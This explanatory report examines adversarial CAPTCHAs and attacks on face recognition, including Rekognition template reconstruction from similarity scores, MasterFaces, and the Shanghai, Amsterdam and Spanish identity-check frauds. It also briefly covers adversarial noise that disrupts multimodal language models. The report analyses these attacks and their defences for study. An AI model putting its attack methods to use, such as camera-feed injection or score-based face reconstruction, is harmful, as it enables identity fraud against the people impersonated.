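The adversarial digits lowered people's success rate by about five percentage points, so about 50 more of every 1,000 users would fail on their first try. The real drop may be larger, because every volunteer solved the ordinary puzzles first and so had more practice before the adversarial ones, and because 116 of the 125 volunteers were aged 30 or under. Practice probably also explains why they solved the altered photographs faster than the ordinary ones.

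For photographs, the solvers had to name the object, while people had to find a matching picture among ten. The table shows that noise hurt the solvers far more than the people, but because the tasks differed, it doesn't show which would do better on the same puzzle.

### Audio versions

Many websites offer an audio CAPTCHA for people who cannot see the picture. It usually plays spoken digits, letters or words over background noise, and the visitor types them in. Speech recognition has made these puzzles easy for programs too. In *Attacks as Defenses* (2023), Abdullah, Karleka and colleagues gave a few of reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles to Google's own speech service, which transcribed them correctly.

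Abdullah and colleagues compared 20 published attacks on speech recognisers and found none suitable for a CAPTCHA. The most promising one removed faint frequencies that people barely hear but recognisers depend on, but an attacker could undo it by adding a little random noise. Their own method, Yeehaw Junction, also removes faint frequencies, then flattens the loudest ones and tests the result with noise added. People can still recognise a vowel from where its peaks lie, even when the peaks are lower. The aim is to make the recogniser return nothing, because a near miss such as "too" would reveal the digit 2.

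Given sounds designed to defeat Microsoft's recogniser, Google's returned an empty answer 93% of the time, IBM's 97% and Wit.ai's 81%. Even if every non-empty answer were correct, a program using Wit.ai would get all six sounds of a typical CAPTCHA right only about once in 21,000 attempts (0.19⁶).

The test with people was less encouraging. The 201 paid participants got roughly a third of Yeehaw Junction's words wrong, averaging 1.21 errors per phrase of three or four words. They did worse on reCAPTCHA's audio, averaging 1.50. Abdullah and colleagues give no pass rate, but a website that required every word to be correct would reject many of these people.

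*AdvCAPTCHA* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 121 sighted people and 11 blind people passed an ordinary six-digit audio CAPTCHA and three adversarial designs. Kenan removes faint frequencies, Devil adds quiet noise computed to mislead speech recognisers, and Volcano pairs each digit that people can hear with a very faint decoy that only a recogniser picks up. The solver combined the answers of five commercial speech services, tested in May 2021.

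| Design | Correct digits needed | Solver passes | Sighted people pass | Blind people pass | Average time, blind people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 6 | 70.1% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 19.7 s |
| Kenan | 5 of 6 | 31.9% | 89.5% | 97.2% | 30.5 s |
| Devil | 5 of 6 | 92.5% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 22.4 s |
| Devil, stricter | 6 of 6 | 61.2% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 22.4 s |
| Volcano | 3 of 6 | 0.2% | 90.1% | 97.2% | 33.0 s |

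People did about as well on the adversarial designs as on the ordinary one partly because Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark. If Kenan required all six digits, the solver's success rate would fall to about 7.5%, but only 60% of sighted people would pass. Under the same rule, 25% of sighted people would pass Volcano.

Volcano gave by far the best protection. When the solver failed, it had nearly always typed at least four decoys, which identified it as a program. But 5.2% of sighted people's attempts looked the same, so a website that blocked anyone who typed decoys would also block some people. Volcano was also the least popular design. Blind participants gave it an average satisfaction score of 1.9 out of 5, and some complained of sudden, high-pitched peaks in the noise.

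### Why the protection fades

An attacker can collect adversarial CAPTCHAs and train a solver on them. Shi and colleagues tried this with LeNet on digits. Its success rate rose from zero to between 21% and 28% when the training examples came only from models other than the website's substitute model, and to between 39% and 49% when they included examples from that model.

Retraining also weakened Yeehaw Junction. A recogniser trained on the altered sounds identified up to 51% of them, so it would solve a six-sound CAPTCHA up to about 1.8% of the time (0.51⁶). This exceeds Abdullah and colleagues' own 1% threshold for counting a CAPTCHA as broken. They suggest making the alteration stronger, which would bring the rate back under 0.5% but also make the sounds harder for people to understand.

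The retrained solvers in Lee and colleagues' study did much worse, passing the adversarial designs at most 5.6% of the time. However, they trained on only about an hour of adversarial audio and passed even the ordinary CAPTCHA just 0.1% of the time, so a better-equipped attacker might succeed far more often.

Litman and Hajaj tested how retraining a solver affects a website's ability to fool it. They retrained a model five times, adding 10,000 altered pictures each time, and counted the rounds they then needed to fool it again. With random wrong labels, the number rose from 43 to 62. With labels from the model's own ranking, it rose only from 21 to 24. A website could therefore keep fooling a solver if it had a copy of the solver, but an attacker has no reason to provide one.

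Noise that pushes a classifier towards "hognose snake" may have no effect on general multimodal models such as GPT-4o. A website may have computed the noise on a classifier that chooses from 1,000 fixed labels, whereas multimodal models are trained on far more varied material and answer in words.

Multimodal large language models are also vulnerable to adversarial noise. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) describes noise that makes their output incoherent, and proposes using it as a CAPTCHA. The researchers computed the noise on a few models they could inspect, and it also disrupted some proprietary ones. But an attacker may be able to remove such noise without retraining the model. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that randomly changing an image before giving it to the model raised performance from near zero to about the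 level of models built to resist attack. Malik did not test CAPTCHAs, which can use stronger noise because the noise doesn't have to be hidden.

Defenders can reply that a CAPTCHA doesn't have to be unbreakable if attacks require enough resources. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to guess how the website generates its noise and collect many examples, which could be expensive. The website can also change its method from time to time, forcing the attacker to start again.

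However, this cost looks small at the prices solving services charge. Shi and colleagues trained LeNet on 50,000 CAPTCHAs, and an attacker could buy that many answers for between $5 and $250. The retrained solver would then need two to five times as many attempts per pass as LeNet needed on ordinary digits. If an attempt costs 0.2 cents, a pass costs between 0.4 and 0.9 cents. That might stop the least profitable spam. The extra attempts would matter more on a site that blocks visitors after a few wrong answers.

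Adversarial noise that people can read through does not stop human workers at solving services, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The price of the workers' labour therefore limits how much any adversarial CAPTCHA can add to the cost of an attack.

### What CAPTCHAs take from legitimate users

A website's legitimate users also have to solve its CAPTCHAs. In *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"*, Searles and Tsudik (2023) report a study in which 1,400 paid participants solved 14,000 ordinary CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use.

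| CAPTCHA | Typical time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, click only | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 s | 81% |
| hCAPTCHA, pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% |
| Arkose puzzles | 18–42 s | no figure |
| Geetest puzzles | 28–30 s | no figure |

Most participants who were shown reCAPTCHA only had to click the box. The others took several times as long. Older participants were generally slower than younger ones. Participants took 26.7% longer on average when the CAPTCHA was part of creating an account than when they had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs, so many earlier studies may have underestimated the burden on users of real websites.

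In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. Those creating accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as those who only solved CAPTCHAs. The dropout rate doesn't measure how many customers a website would lose to one CAPTCHA, because participants faced a series of them and may have left for other reasons. Still, doubling the pay halved the dropout rate among those creating accounts, which suggests that many people weigh the effort against the reward.

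Blind people have a harder time. Abdullah and colleagues cite earlier research in which the intended users of audio CAPTCHAs passed less than half the time. A screen reader reads the page aloud, and its speech can overlap with the recording. The user has to remember the digits while finding the answer box by ear, and cannot check them against a picture. The blind participants in Lee and colleagues' study did much better, but there were only 11 of them, their average age was 29, and they were confident with spoken English digits.

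An audio alternative does not help someone who is both deaf and blind. A deaf person who can see may be able to solve a visual CAPTCHA, but not an audio-only one. Sight and hearing both tend to decline with age, so an older person may struggle with both versions. Studies of adversarial CAPTCHAs provide little evidence about these groups. The sighted participants in Lee and colleagues' study all had normal or corrected hearing, and Shi and colleagues report their volunteers' age, gender and education but not their eyesight. Visible noise could be a much greater obstacle for someone with low vision than for a student with good eyesight.

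For many uses, this burden is large compared with the harm the CAPTCHA prevents. For example, if a picture puzzle takes 20 seconds and people pass it 81% of the time, each visitor needs about 25 seconds, including repeated tries. If the visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, that is about 10 cents, at least 20 times what a bot's owner pays a solving service.

Suppose a comment form that gets 1,000 genuine comments a month uses the puzzle. Those visitors would spend nearly seven hours in total solving it. If a moderator can delete a spam comment in five seconds, the puzzle has to block about 5,000 of them a month to save as much time as it takes. It may well block that many from crude bots, but spam filters could catch many of the same comments without taking any of the visitors' time.

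A login page that protects money or medical records can justify a longer delay, especially if the site shows a puzzle only for suspicious attempts. But shutting out a legitimate user also does more harm there than on a comment form, where they lose little. A blind person who can't get past the CAPTCHA on a bank or government website may need someone else's help to manage their own affairs.

Some newer checks don't use a puzzle. Xu and colleagues describe Apple's system, which since iOS 16 can verify visitors whose device and account are in good standing without requiring them to see, hear or solve anything. People without a suitable device still need another way to pass the check.

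## Impersonating a face in the laboratory: printed glasses and Amazon Rekognition

To impersonate someone to a face recognition system, an attacker has to produce a match with that particular person, whereas a program can pass a CAPTCHA just by seeming human. Researchers have impersonated people in laboratories with success rates from under 1% to 100%. The rates vary mainly because the experiments differ in what the attacker knew about the system, how strict its threshold was, and whether the attack had to work through a camera.

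### Printed glasses

An attacker standing in front of a camera has much less control over the image than one who can edit any pixel in the file. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) altered whole faces in image files and made a recognition network misidentify them every time. They had to change each pixel by only 1.7 brightness levels on average, but printing and scanning a picture changes its pixels by an average of 22.9 levels, which would hide such a faint pattern.

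They therefore put a stronger pattern on glasses frames that covered about 6.5% of the image. They computed each pattern to work on many photographs of the wearer, so that it would still work if the wearer's head turned slightly. Printing one cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of a camera. They tested the photographs on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Each wearer tried to dodge recognition and to pass as a randomly chosen target. The table gives the share of each session's 30 to 50 photographs that fooled the network. In the last column, a photograph counts only if the network assigned the target a probability of at least 85% (10-person network) or 90% (143-person network).

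| People the network knows | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

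Dodging was easier than impersonation because any wrong name counted as a success. Success at impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces. The threshold stopped the two weakest attempts completely but did not affect the two strongest. Wearer C could not dodge the 10-person network at all with ordinary frames and needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image. C was the only person in that network's training pictures who wore glasses, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with C.

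The test favoured the attackers in several ways. They had white-box access to both networks. They took the photographs at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, and the wearers kept a neutral expression. The networks also chose from a short list of known people, whereas most current systems compare templates and can match people they were never trained on. Six pairings of wearer and target are too few to estimate how often a new attacker would succeed.

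Adversarial glasses performed less well in a more recent comparison. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* lists an impersonation rate of 9.1% for the glasses and 26.7% for its own patch. The same patch reached 54% against a different recognition model, so the rate also depended heavily on the model.

Sharif and colleagues also ran a smaller test that has proved more relevant to later work. They attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internals they could not see, by drawing coloured glasses onto image files. Face++ returned the three likeliest names with a confidence score for each, and a program used these scores to measure its progress towards the target. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month. The researchers did not print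 these glasses or show them to a camera.

### Reflections and phone screens

Two physical attacks from 2026 did not require access to the target system's internals. The first, *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), is based on Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to stand among the actors. The attack uses a reflection to lay one person's face over another's before the light reaches the camera. Fitzsimmons and Czajka recorded pictures of 100 people this way and tested 8,482 video frames on five open recognition models.

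| Model | Accepted as someone else, false match rate 5% | Accepted as the intended target, 5% | Accepted as someone else, false match rate 1% | Accepted as the intended target, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

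The highest figure, 32.75%, is the least impressive. At a false match rate of 5%, one stranger in 20 would match the target without trying, so ArcFace's 6.73% for the intended target is barely better than chance. Most of the other accepted frames matched a third person whose face was in neither picture. Such a match could get an attacker through a door that admits anyone on a staff list, but not into a chosen person's account.

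The result for buffalo_l is stronger evidence. At a false match rate of 1%, it accepted 7.26% of frames as the intended target, about seven times the rate for strangers. A camera also captures many frames of each visitor, and buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27% of the videos. However, a bank might choose a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times stricter, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test any rate that strict.

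Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that three liveness detectors classified about 80–96% of the attack frames as showing a live person. It is hard to tell from this how much the reflection mattered, because the "attackers" were photographs on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject, and the same detectors accepted 90–95% of those photographs without any reflection. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that an experiment with living people would not change their conclusions. That may be true of the face matching, but the liveness detectors were already failing without the reflection.

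In the second attack, volunteers held a phone displaying adversarial patches near their mouths in front of a commercial face recognition camera (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026, *From Pixels to Reality*). This was a dodging attack by authorised users.

Leonenkova and colleagues computed the patches on three open models and relied on the patches to work against the camera too. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each kind of patch. The two new kinds worked 56% and 48% of the time, compared with 24–28% for three earlier kinds displayed in the same way. Blank screens and random patterns did not prevent recognition, so the patches did not work simply because the phone hid too much of the face. The researchers told the camera's maker what they had found.

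This is better evidence about real equipment than the tests on open models, but it covers only one camera and five people. The severity also depends on how the camera is used. An employee who dodges recognition at an office door stays outside, but dodging matters more where a camera is used to find people on a watchlist, or where someone wants privacy from it.

### How similarity scores reveal a face

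Amazon Rekognition is a service that businesses can build into their own products. Its face comparison takes two pictures and returns a score from 0 to 100, and the business decides what score counts as a match. The default threshold is 80, but Amazon recommends 99 where highly accurate matches are important, such as in law enforcement. The score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person, and Amazon does not publish the formula behind it.

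*Breaking High Confidence*, by Changjin Kim and three colleagues at Hanyang University, reports an attack that works at this recommended setting. The attacker needs to see the scores Rekognition returns, but does not need a photograph of the target or any knowledge of how Rekognition works internally.

Similarity scores can reveal information about an enrolled template. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but a simplified one might have only two, such as (0.6, 0.8). Comparing it with the template (1, 0) gives a similarity of 0.6, and comparing it with (0, 1) gives 0.8. Anyone who knows the two comparison templates and their scores can work out the enrolled template without having seen the face. In general, each score measures how close the enrolled face is to one known point in the vector space, so several scores together narrow down where it can be.

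Two faces that are close together in one well-trained face recognition model's vector space are usually about as close in another's. An attacker who cannot see Rekognition's templates can therefore use its scores to estimate where the enrolled face would lie in an open model's vector space, and then generate a picture whose vector is near that point.

Three kinds of error make the picture less accurate. The two models do not agree perfectly, 100 scores are too few to determine a template of hundreds of numbers, and the generated picture may not land exactly where the attacker intended. In an experiment with an open model, pictures from an earlier method, published in 2024, had an average similarity of 0.33 to the enrolled faces. About 0.2% of them passed the threshold of 0.52, which was set for a false match rate of one in a million. An idealised version removed the first and third errors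 and reduced the second as far as possible. Its pictures had an average similarity of 0.64, and more than 97% passed.

The strict threshold had therefore stopped an inaccurate attack, but a more accurate one could get through. Kim and colleagues found ways to reduce all three errors without more queries. They tested their method on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of face photographs. They enrolled one photograph from each of its 3,000 same-person pairs and allowed 100 score queries per enrolled photograph.

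| Rekognition threshold | Earlier method, as Kim and colleagues reproduced it | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (default) | 21.13% | 99.90% |
| 90 | 9.27% | 99.83% |
| 99 (recommended for high-stakes use) | 0.33% | 92.80% |

On two harder collections, with larger differences in age or pose between photographs of the same person, the new method succeeded 95.24% and 96.87% of the time at threshold 99. The reproduced figures for the earlier method are somewhat lower than the original ones, perhaps because Amazon had since updated its model. At threshold 90, for example, the original figure was 13.9%. This difference is much too small to explain the new method's gain.

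Earlier attacks of this kind needed far more queries. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) described its method as the first to recover recognisable faces from similarity scores alone, and Kim and colleagues report that it needed 50,000 queries. A 2023 method still used 4,000. When limited to about 100 queries, such methods succeeded only about 1% of the time, even at much looser thresholds.

The new method's pictures barely resemble the people they impersonate, so a person comparing the two would probably notice the difference, but software that uses only the score would not detect it.

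### Why one in a million does not stop an attacker

Kim and colleagues also attacked three open models at thresholds they estimated to give a false match rate of one in a million. The attacks succeeded 32.63%, 84.93% and 89.27% of the time on LFW. By comparison, a stranger who tried 100 randomly chosen faces at those thresholds would have about a one in 10,000 chance of a match.

These figures are consistent with the false match rate, which covers only chance matches between people who are not trying to deceive the system. An attacker with access to the scores can use them to aim for the small area around the enrolled face in the vector space. Similarly, a thief facing a combination lock with a million settings has a one in a million chance per guess, but much better odds if they can feel when each wheel is in the right place.

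Raising the threshold further may lock out the account's owner before the attacker. On AgeDB, one of the harder collections, the most resistant of the three models accepted 32.0% of genuine pairs and 50.3% of the attack pictures at the one-in-a-million setting. At one in 100,000, it accepted 91.8% of genuine pairs and 99.9% of the attack pictures. The attacker has an advantage because the attack picture is made to match the template of the enrolled photograph, while the real person may have aged or be facing another way.

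The one-in-a-million threshold is uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated it from random samples of 4,096 people, which give about 8.4 million pairs, so only the eight or so most similar pairs in each sample determined the result. For the most resistant model, the threshold rose from 0.30 at one in 100,000 to 0.52 at one in a million, a much larger jump than between the looser settings. One possible explanation is that the collection contained a few people under two names. If so, the threshold was too strict, and both the attacker and genuine users would succeed more often at the true one-in-a-million setting. Kim and colleagues also think their thresholds probably understate the attack's success.

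### Faces that match many people

Most users of a face login learn only whether the system accepted them, not their score, and it may lock them out after a few failures. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker under these conditions who had 5, 10 or 30 login attempts and no information about the enrolled person.

A MasterFace is an artificial face built to match as many different people as possible. Templates are not spread evenly through the vector space, so in a crowded region one well-placed face can fall within the match threshold of many people. Earlier MasterFaces worked on older recognition models, but follow-up studies found them no better than ordinary strangers' faces against modern models.

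The new study revived the idea by giving the attacker paid access to the same commercial service that the target system uses. The attacker compares only their own pictures there, so they don't need access to the target's scores or account. The comparisons show how the service arranges faces and which regions are crowded. For Rekognition, this had a one-time cost of about $100.

The table shows the share of enrolled LFW faces that an attacker could match on Rekognition within the permitted number of attempts.

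| False match rate | Attempts | Randomly chosen faces | MasterFaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.493% | 1.365% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.920% | 5.218% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% |

MasterFaces did 1.75 to 6.57 times as well as random faces across all the Rekognition tests, and up to 9.5 times as well on open models. Some of these multiples depend on very few successes. In a second collection of 10,572 faces, for example, the 1.75-fold gain came from a success rate of 0.014%, which is only one or two people.

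The absolute rates are low, so a MasterFace would be a poor way to get into one chosen account at a strict threshold. Even with 30 attempts, the attacker would fail more than 99.8% of the time at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. It is more dangerous where any account will do. If ρ is the chance of matching one person and a system searches N people, Paik and colleagues give the chance of at least one match as:

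1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

If a door opens for any of 1,000 employees at the strictest setting in the table, an attacker has about a 34% chance of getting in with 30 random faces (ρ = 0.041%) and about a 68% chance with 30 MasterFaces (ρ = 0.114%). An operator who looked only at the rate of 1 in 100,000 would underestimate both chances, because that rate covers a single comparison between two people.

MasterFaces and the attack by Kim and colleagues show that a false match rate can understate the risk from an attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can be somewhat more likely to match than a stranger, while one who can see scores for the target can be thousands of times more likely. A business therefore has to know who can see its scores to judge which result applies to it.

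### What the Rekognition test left out

Kim and colleagues sent image files straight to Rekognition. They did not show a picture to a camera, get past a liveness check or attack any live service. Printing a face or displaying it on a screen would change its colours and shape, and the 92.8% figure does not measure how many pictures would still work after those changes. Paik and colleagues also tested only image files.

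Kim and colleagues reply that these defences address a different weakness from the one their attack exploits, which is how the recogniser turns a picture into a template. Improving the liveness check does not fix that. They suggest that an attacker could combine the pictures from their attack with existing ways to deceive a camera, but leave testing this to future work.

This is a good reason to fix the recogniser, but 92.8% is not an estimate of how often someone could break into an account, because the attacker has to pass both the matching stage and the liveness check in the same attempt. If a picture passed the matching stage 92.8% of the time and, independently, the liveness check 10% of the time, the attack would succeed about 9% of the time. The real figure could be higher or lower, because nobody has measured how often these pictures pass a liveness check. Criminals who inject video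 into an identity check avoid the camera, but they still have to supply a face that seems alive.

Access to the scores is a greater obstacle for an outsider. Paik and colleagues regard attackers who can see a target's scores as insiders, such as a developer of the service, and note that international standards often treat such access as unrealistic. Seunghun Paik and Jae Hong Seo also co-wrote *Breaking High Confidence*, so the disagreement is less about facts than about which attacker to plan for. Banks and governments do have dishonest employees and contractors, but fraudsters with phones far outnumber them.

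Many attackers could more easily use a good photograph of the victim than reconstruct a face from scores. Sharif and colleagues noted in 2016 that earlier researchers had impersonated people with pictures from social networks, although liveness checks could largely stop this. Reconstruction is most useful when the attacker cannot find a picture of the victim, or has an account number but does not know whose it is.

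This kind of attack might matter in a use that AWS describes, where an employee presents a badge and Rekognition confirms the face with a similarity score of 99, without human review. Anyone who passes both checks gets the access that the badge allows. According to Kim and colleagues, the first reconstructed face costs about 20 cents in fees and each further one about 10 cents, so the fees would not deter anyone who could get the scores and a badge. The employer bears most of the loss, but the impersonated employee may be suspected because the records show their name.

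The employer can cancel a stolen badge in minutes, but the employee cannot change their face. A new enrolment photograph may not keep the attacker out, because photographs of the same person have similar templates. The badge still limits the damage, since an attacker who reconstructs a hundred faces also needs a badge for each one. A guard would limit it further, as they would easily notice someone holding a picture up to the camera.

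### Hiding scores and changing the model

The simplest defence is to tell users only whether they passed. Outsiders then lack the similarity scores they need for the reconstruction, and genuine customers lose little because few have any use for their scores. Kim and colleagues point out that this does not stop insiders, because the business's own software still receives the scores. The business can restrict which employees and programs have access to them and record each use.

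Rounding the scores is a weaker measure. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) reports that rounding did not stop a reconstruction method that gradually improved its guesses. Paik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores, which would make it harder to work out how a service arranges faces. They did not test this, but they have some indirect evidence for it, because their attack gained less on Rekognition than on open models, which they attribute to errors in converting Amazon's scores into similarities. Too much noise would cause mistakes for legitimate customers whose scores are near the threshold.

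Hiding scores from login users does not stop a MasterFace attack, because the attacker can pay the face recognition service, as an ordinary customer, to compare their own pictures. A business could try to conceal which service it uses, but rules on handling face data sometimes require it to disclose this. Limiting attempts does help. On Rekognition, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting the limit from 30 attempts to 5 reduced the MasterFace success rate from 0.114% to 0.046%.

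Query limits have more effect on reconstruction if they are low enough. At threshold 99, success stayed low with few queries and rose sharply after about 50. At thresholds 80 and 90, it approached 100% with 60 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries per account would have stopped the methods that needed at least 4,000, but is now useless. A limit of five or ten would give the attacker very little information. Here too, the limit has to cover the business's internal systems as well as its login page, or an insider can avoid it.

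Some providers also look for sequences of queries in which each picture is a slightly improved version of the last. This check is less likely to catch the new attack, because the attack's queries do not depend on previous answers.

The last group of defences changes the recognition model. One model that Kim and colleagues tested spreads templates more evenly through the vector space, so an attacker learns less from 100 scores about where a particular face lies. At a false match rate of one in a million, the attack succeeded against this model 41.33% of the time, compared with 84.93% and 89.27% for two others with the same network design. The reduction is substantial, but an attacker could still get into about two accounts in five.

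Another alternative, which follows a proposal in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), cut the success rate to 0.13%. It arranges faces differently from the open models, so an attacker who uses one of those models misjudges where the enrolled face lies. The researchers kept the attacker's model the same in this test. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to train a model that arranges faces in a similar way, and the test does not show how well the defence would work against that.

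A business that buys face recognition from Amazon cannot make this change, because Amazon controls the model. But the business can decide who sees the scores, how many attempts to allow, and what a person has to present besides a face.

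## The Shanghai tax fraud and other attacks on remote identity checks

In the best-documented crimes against face checks, the attackers obtained pictures of real people, altered or animated them, and submitted the results to checks that applicants complete remotely. They did not wear patterned glasses or reconstruct a template from similarity scores.

Banks call this a "know your customer" (KYC) check. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) explains that the check usually has at least two steps. Software validates a picture of the applicant's identity document, then compares the face on the document with a live picture or short video. The bank often has no stored image of a new customer's face, so the applicant supplies both, and an attacker can alter either one.

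### How the Shanghai fraud worked

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai said they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, for a tax invoice fraud that began in 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how the fraud worked, drawing on a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph.

The pair bought high-definition photographs and personal data on an online black market. An app turned the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, shook, blinked and opened their mouths, as if responding to a liveness check. During the face check, a specially prepared phone sent the video instead of its camera feed. Once they passed the check, they could use a shell company to issue false tax invoices to clients.

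This was an injection attack. The face recogniser may have correctly matched the face in the video to the victim, but the system wrongly accepted the video as live.

The materials for these attacks were cheap. *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* ("Who is selling our face data?"), a Xinhua report by Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), describes a seller who offered 20,000 sets of photographs of people holding their identity cards, at 0.5 yuan (about 7 US cents) a set. Other sellers offered tools and tutorials for animating photographs. Customers could also pay someone 30 to 250 yuan ($4.58 to $38.15) to defeat a face check for them, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*.

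### What the $76 million measures

Accounts of the Shanghai case differ on the sum involved and on whether it was the value of the false invoices or the money the pair made. The South China Morning Post gives the value of the invoices as 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million). Biometric Update, citing that article, wrote that the pair "netted" this sum. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, includes the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), the version in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the two fraudulently collected $77 million. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) mentions "losses of over $77 million".

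The evidence supports the first reading. The newspaper attributes its figure to the prosecutors, and ID Tech's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics* also gives it as the value of the invoices. The $77 million is probably the same 500 million yuan converted at about 6.49 yuan to the dollar instead of 6.56. Neither AVID nor MITRE describes separate evidence of money collected or lost.

The value on an invoice in this case was the price of a sale that never took place. Buyers pay for false invoices to lower their own tax. *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (Chen, 2023), for example, describes a gang that sold invoices to oil firms to help them claim back value-added tax (VAT).

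If the 500 million yuan excludes VAT, and every buyer used the invoices to reclaim VAT at 13%, China's standard rate since 2019, the state would lose 65 million yuan, or about $10 million. If the buyers also deducted the full 500 million as a business cost, they would avoid another 125 million in company tax at the usual rate of 25%. The total loss of 190 million yuan, or about $29 million, would be well under half the value of the invoices.

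The sellers make less than this, because they only get a share of what their clients save. In another case, China Services Info's *Media company accused of significant tax evasion* reports that a consultancy suspected of running shell companies had received a portion of the tax refunds, about 30 million yuan. Officials can also recover very little tax compared with the value of the invoices. VATupdate's *Tax Evasion Scandal* (2025), a partly AI-written summary of a Chinese tax notice, describes 2.9 billion yuan of false invoices and just over 30 million yuan of recovered tax, or about 1%. The true loss may have been larger, since officials may not have recovered everything.

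No source gives how much Wu and Zhou earned or how much the state lost. The fraud was far from China's largest by invoice value. Global Times' *China's tax authorities investigate, penalize 5 cases of tax fraud* (2021) describes another that involved 6.44 billion yuan of false invoices and 436 shell companies.

### The ABN AMRO accounts

In June 2026, a court in Amsterdam sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, for using deepfakes to open accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. At the trial in March, he was accused of opening 46 accounts, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The final number was 47, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, which quotes the judgment.

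For some selfies, the man submitted a blend of his own face and the one on the identity document. In other cases he altered the document, either pasting in a different photograph of its holder or blending his own face into the passport photo.

A blended picture can match two different people because a face system only checks whether two templates are similar enough. In a simplified system, suppose the fraudster's template is (1, 0) and the victim's is (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. If the blend's template is halfway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71), its similarity to each is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.6, the blend matches both people, even though they do not match each other.

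The man got some of the documents by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking would-be tenants for a copy of their identification. The bank began investigating in May 2025, after it found an account opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie. None of the reports explains how that application passed the check.

The man told the court he knew nothing about deepfakes. According to NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts*, he said he had answered a TikTok post offering easy work, and that a contact known only as "Mick" had paid him in cryptocurrency for pictures and videos of himself. The court convicted him, but he may not have acted alone. Police arrested a 38-year-old suspect in October 2026, and Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten* reports that a court extended the suspect's detention by 30 days.

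The court ordered the convicted man to pay the bank just over €13,000, or about €280 per account. The full harm was greater, because several people lost money when criminals used the accounts for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank.

### The Spanish certificates

In August 2026, Spanish police announced that they had arrested a man in Murcia whom they accuse of attacking a company that issues electronic certificates, which let their holders sign documents online. Police say he planned to use the signatures for later frauds.

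The company checked applicants by video call. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, the man appeared on these calls with forged identity cards while software changed his face in real time to match the photograph on each card. He made 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people. During one call the software lagged, and the company's staff saw his real face for about a second.

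Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) notes that police have not said how many attempts succeeded, so the case cannot be counted as 38 successful attacks. Police have also not described any losses from the certificates, and the man has so far only been accused.

The investigation began when the company noticed a series of suspicious requests, so it had a warning besides the glitch. Someone who looks at all the requests together may notice a pattern even if the person on a video call misses a good face swap.

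### iProov's test

In December 2025, MITRE added to ATLAS a test by iProov, a British company that sells face verification. iProov's own staff replaced a phone's camera feed with a live face swap and passed a mobile identity check as someone else.

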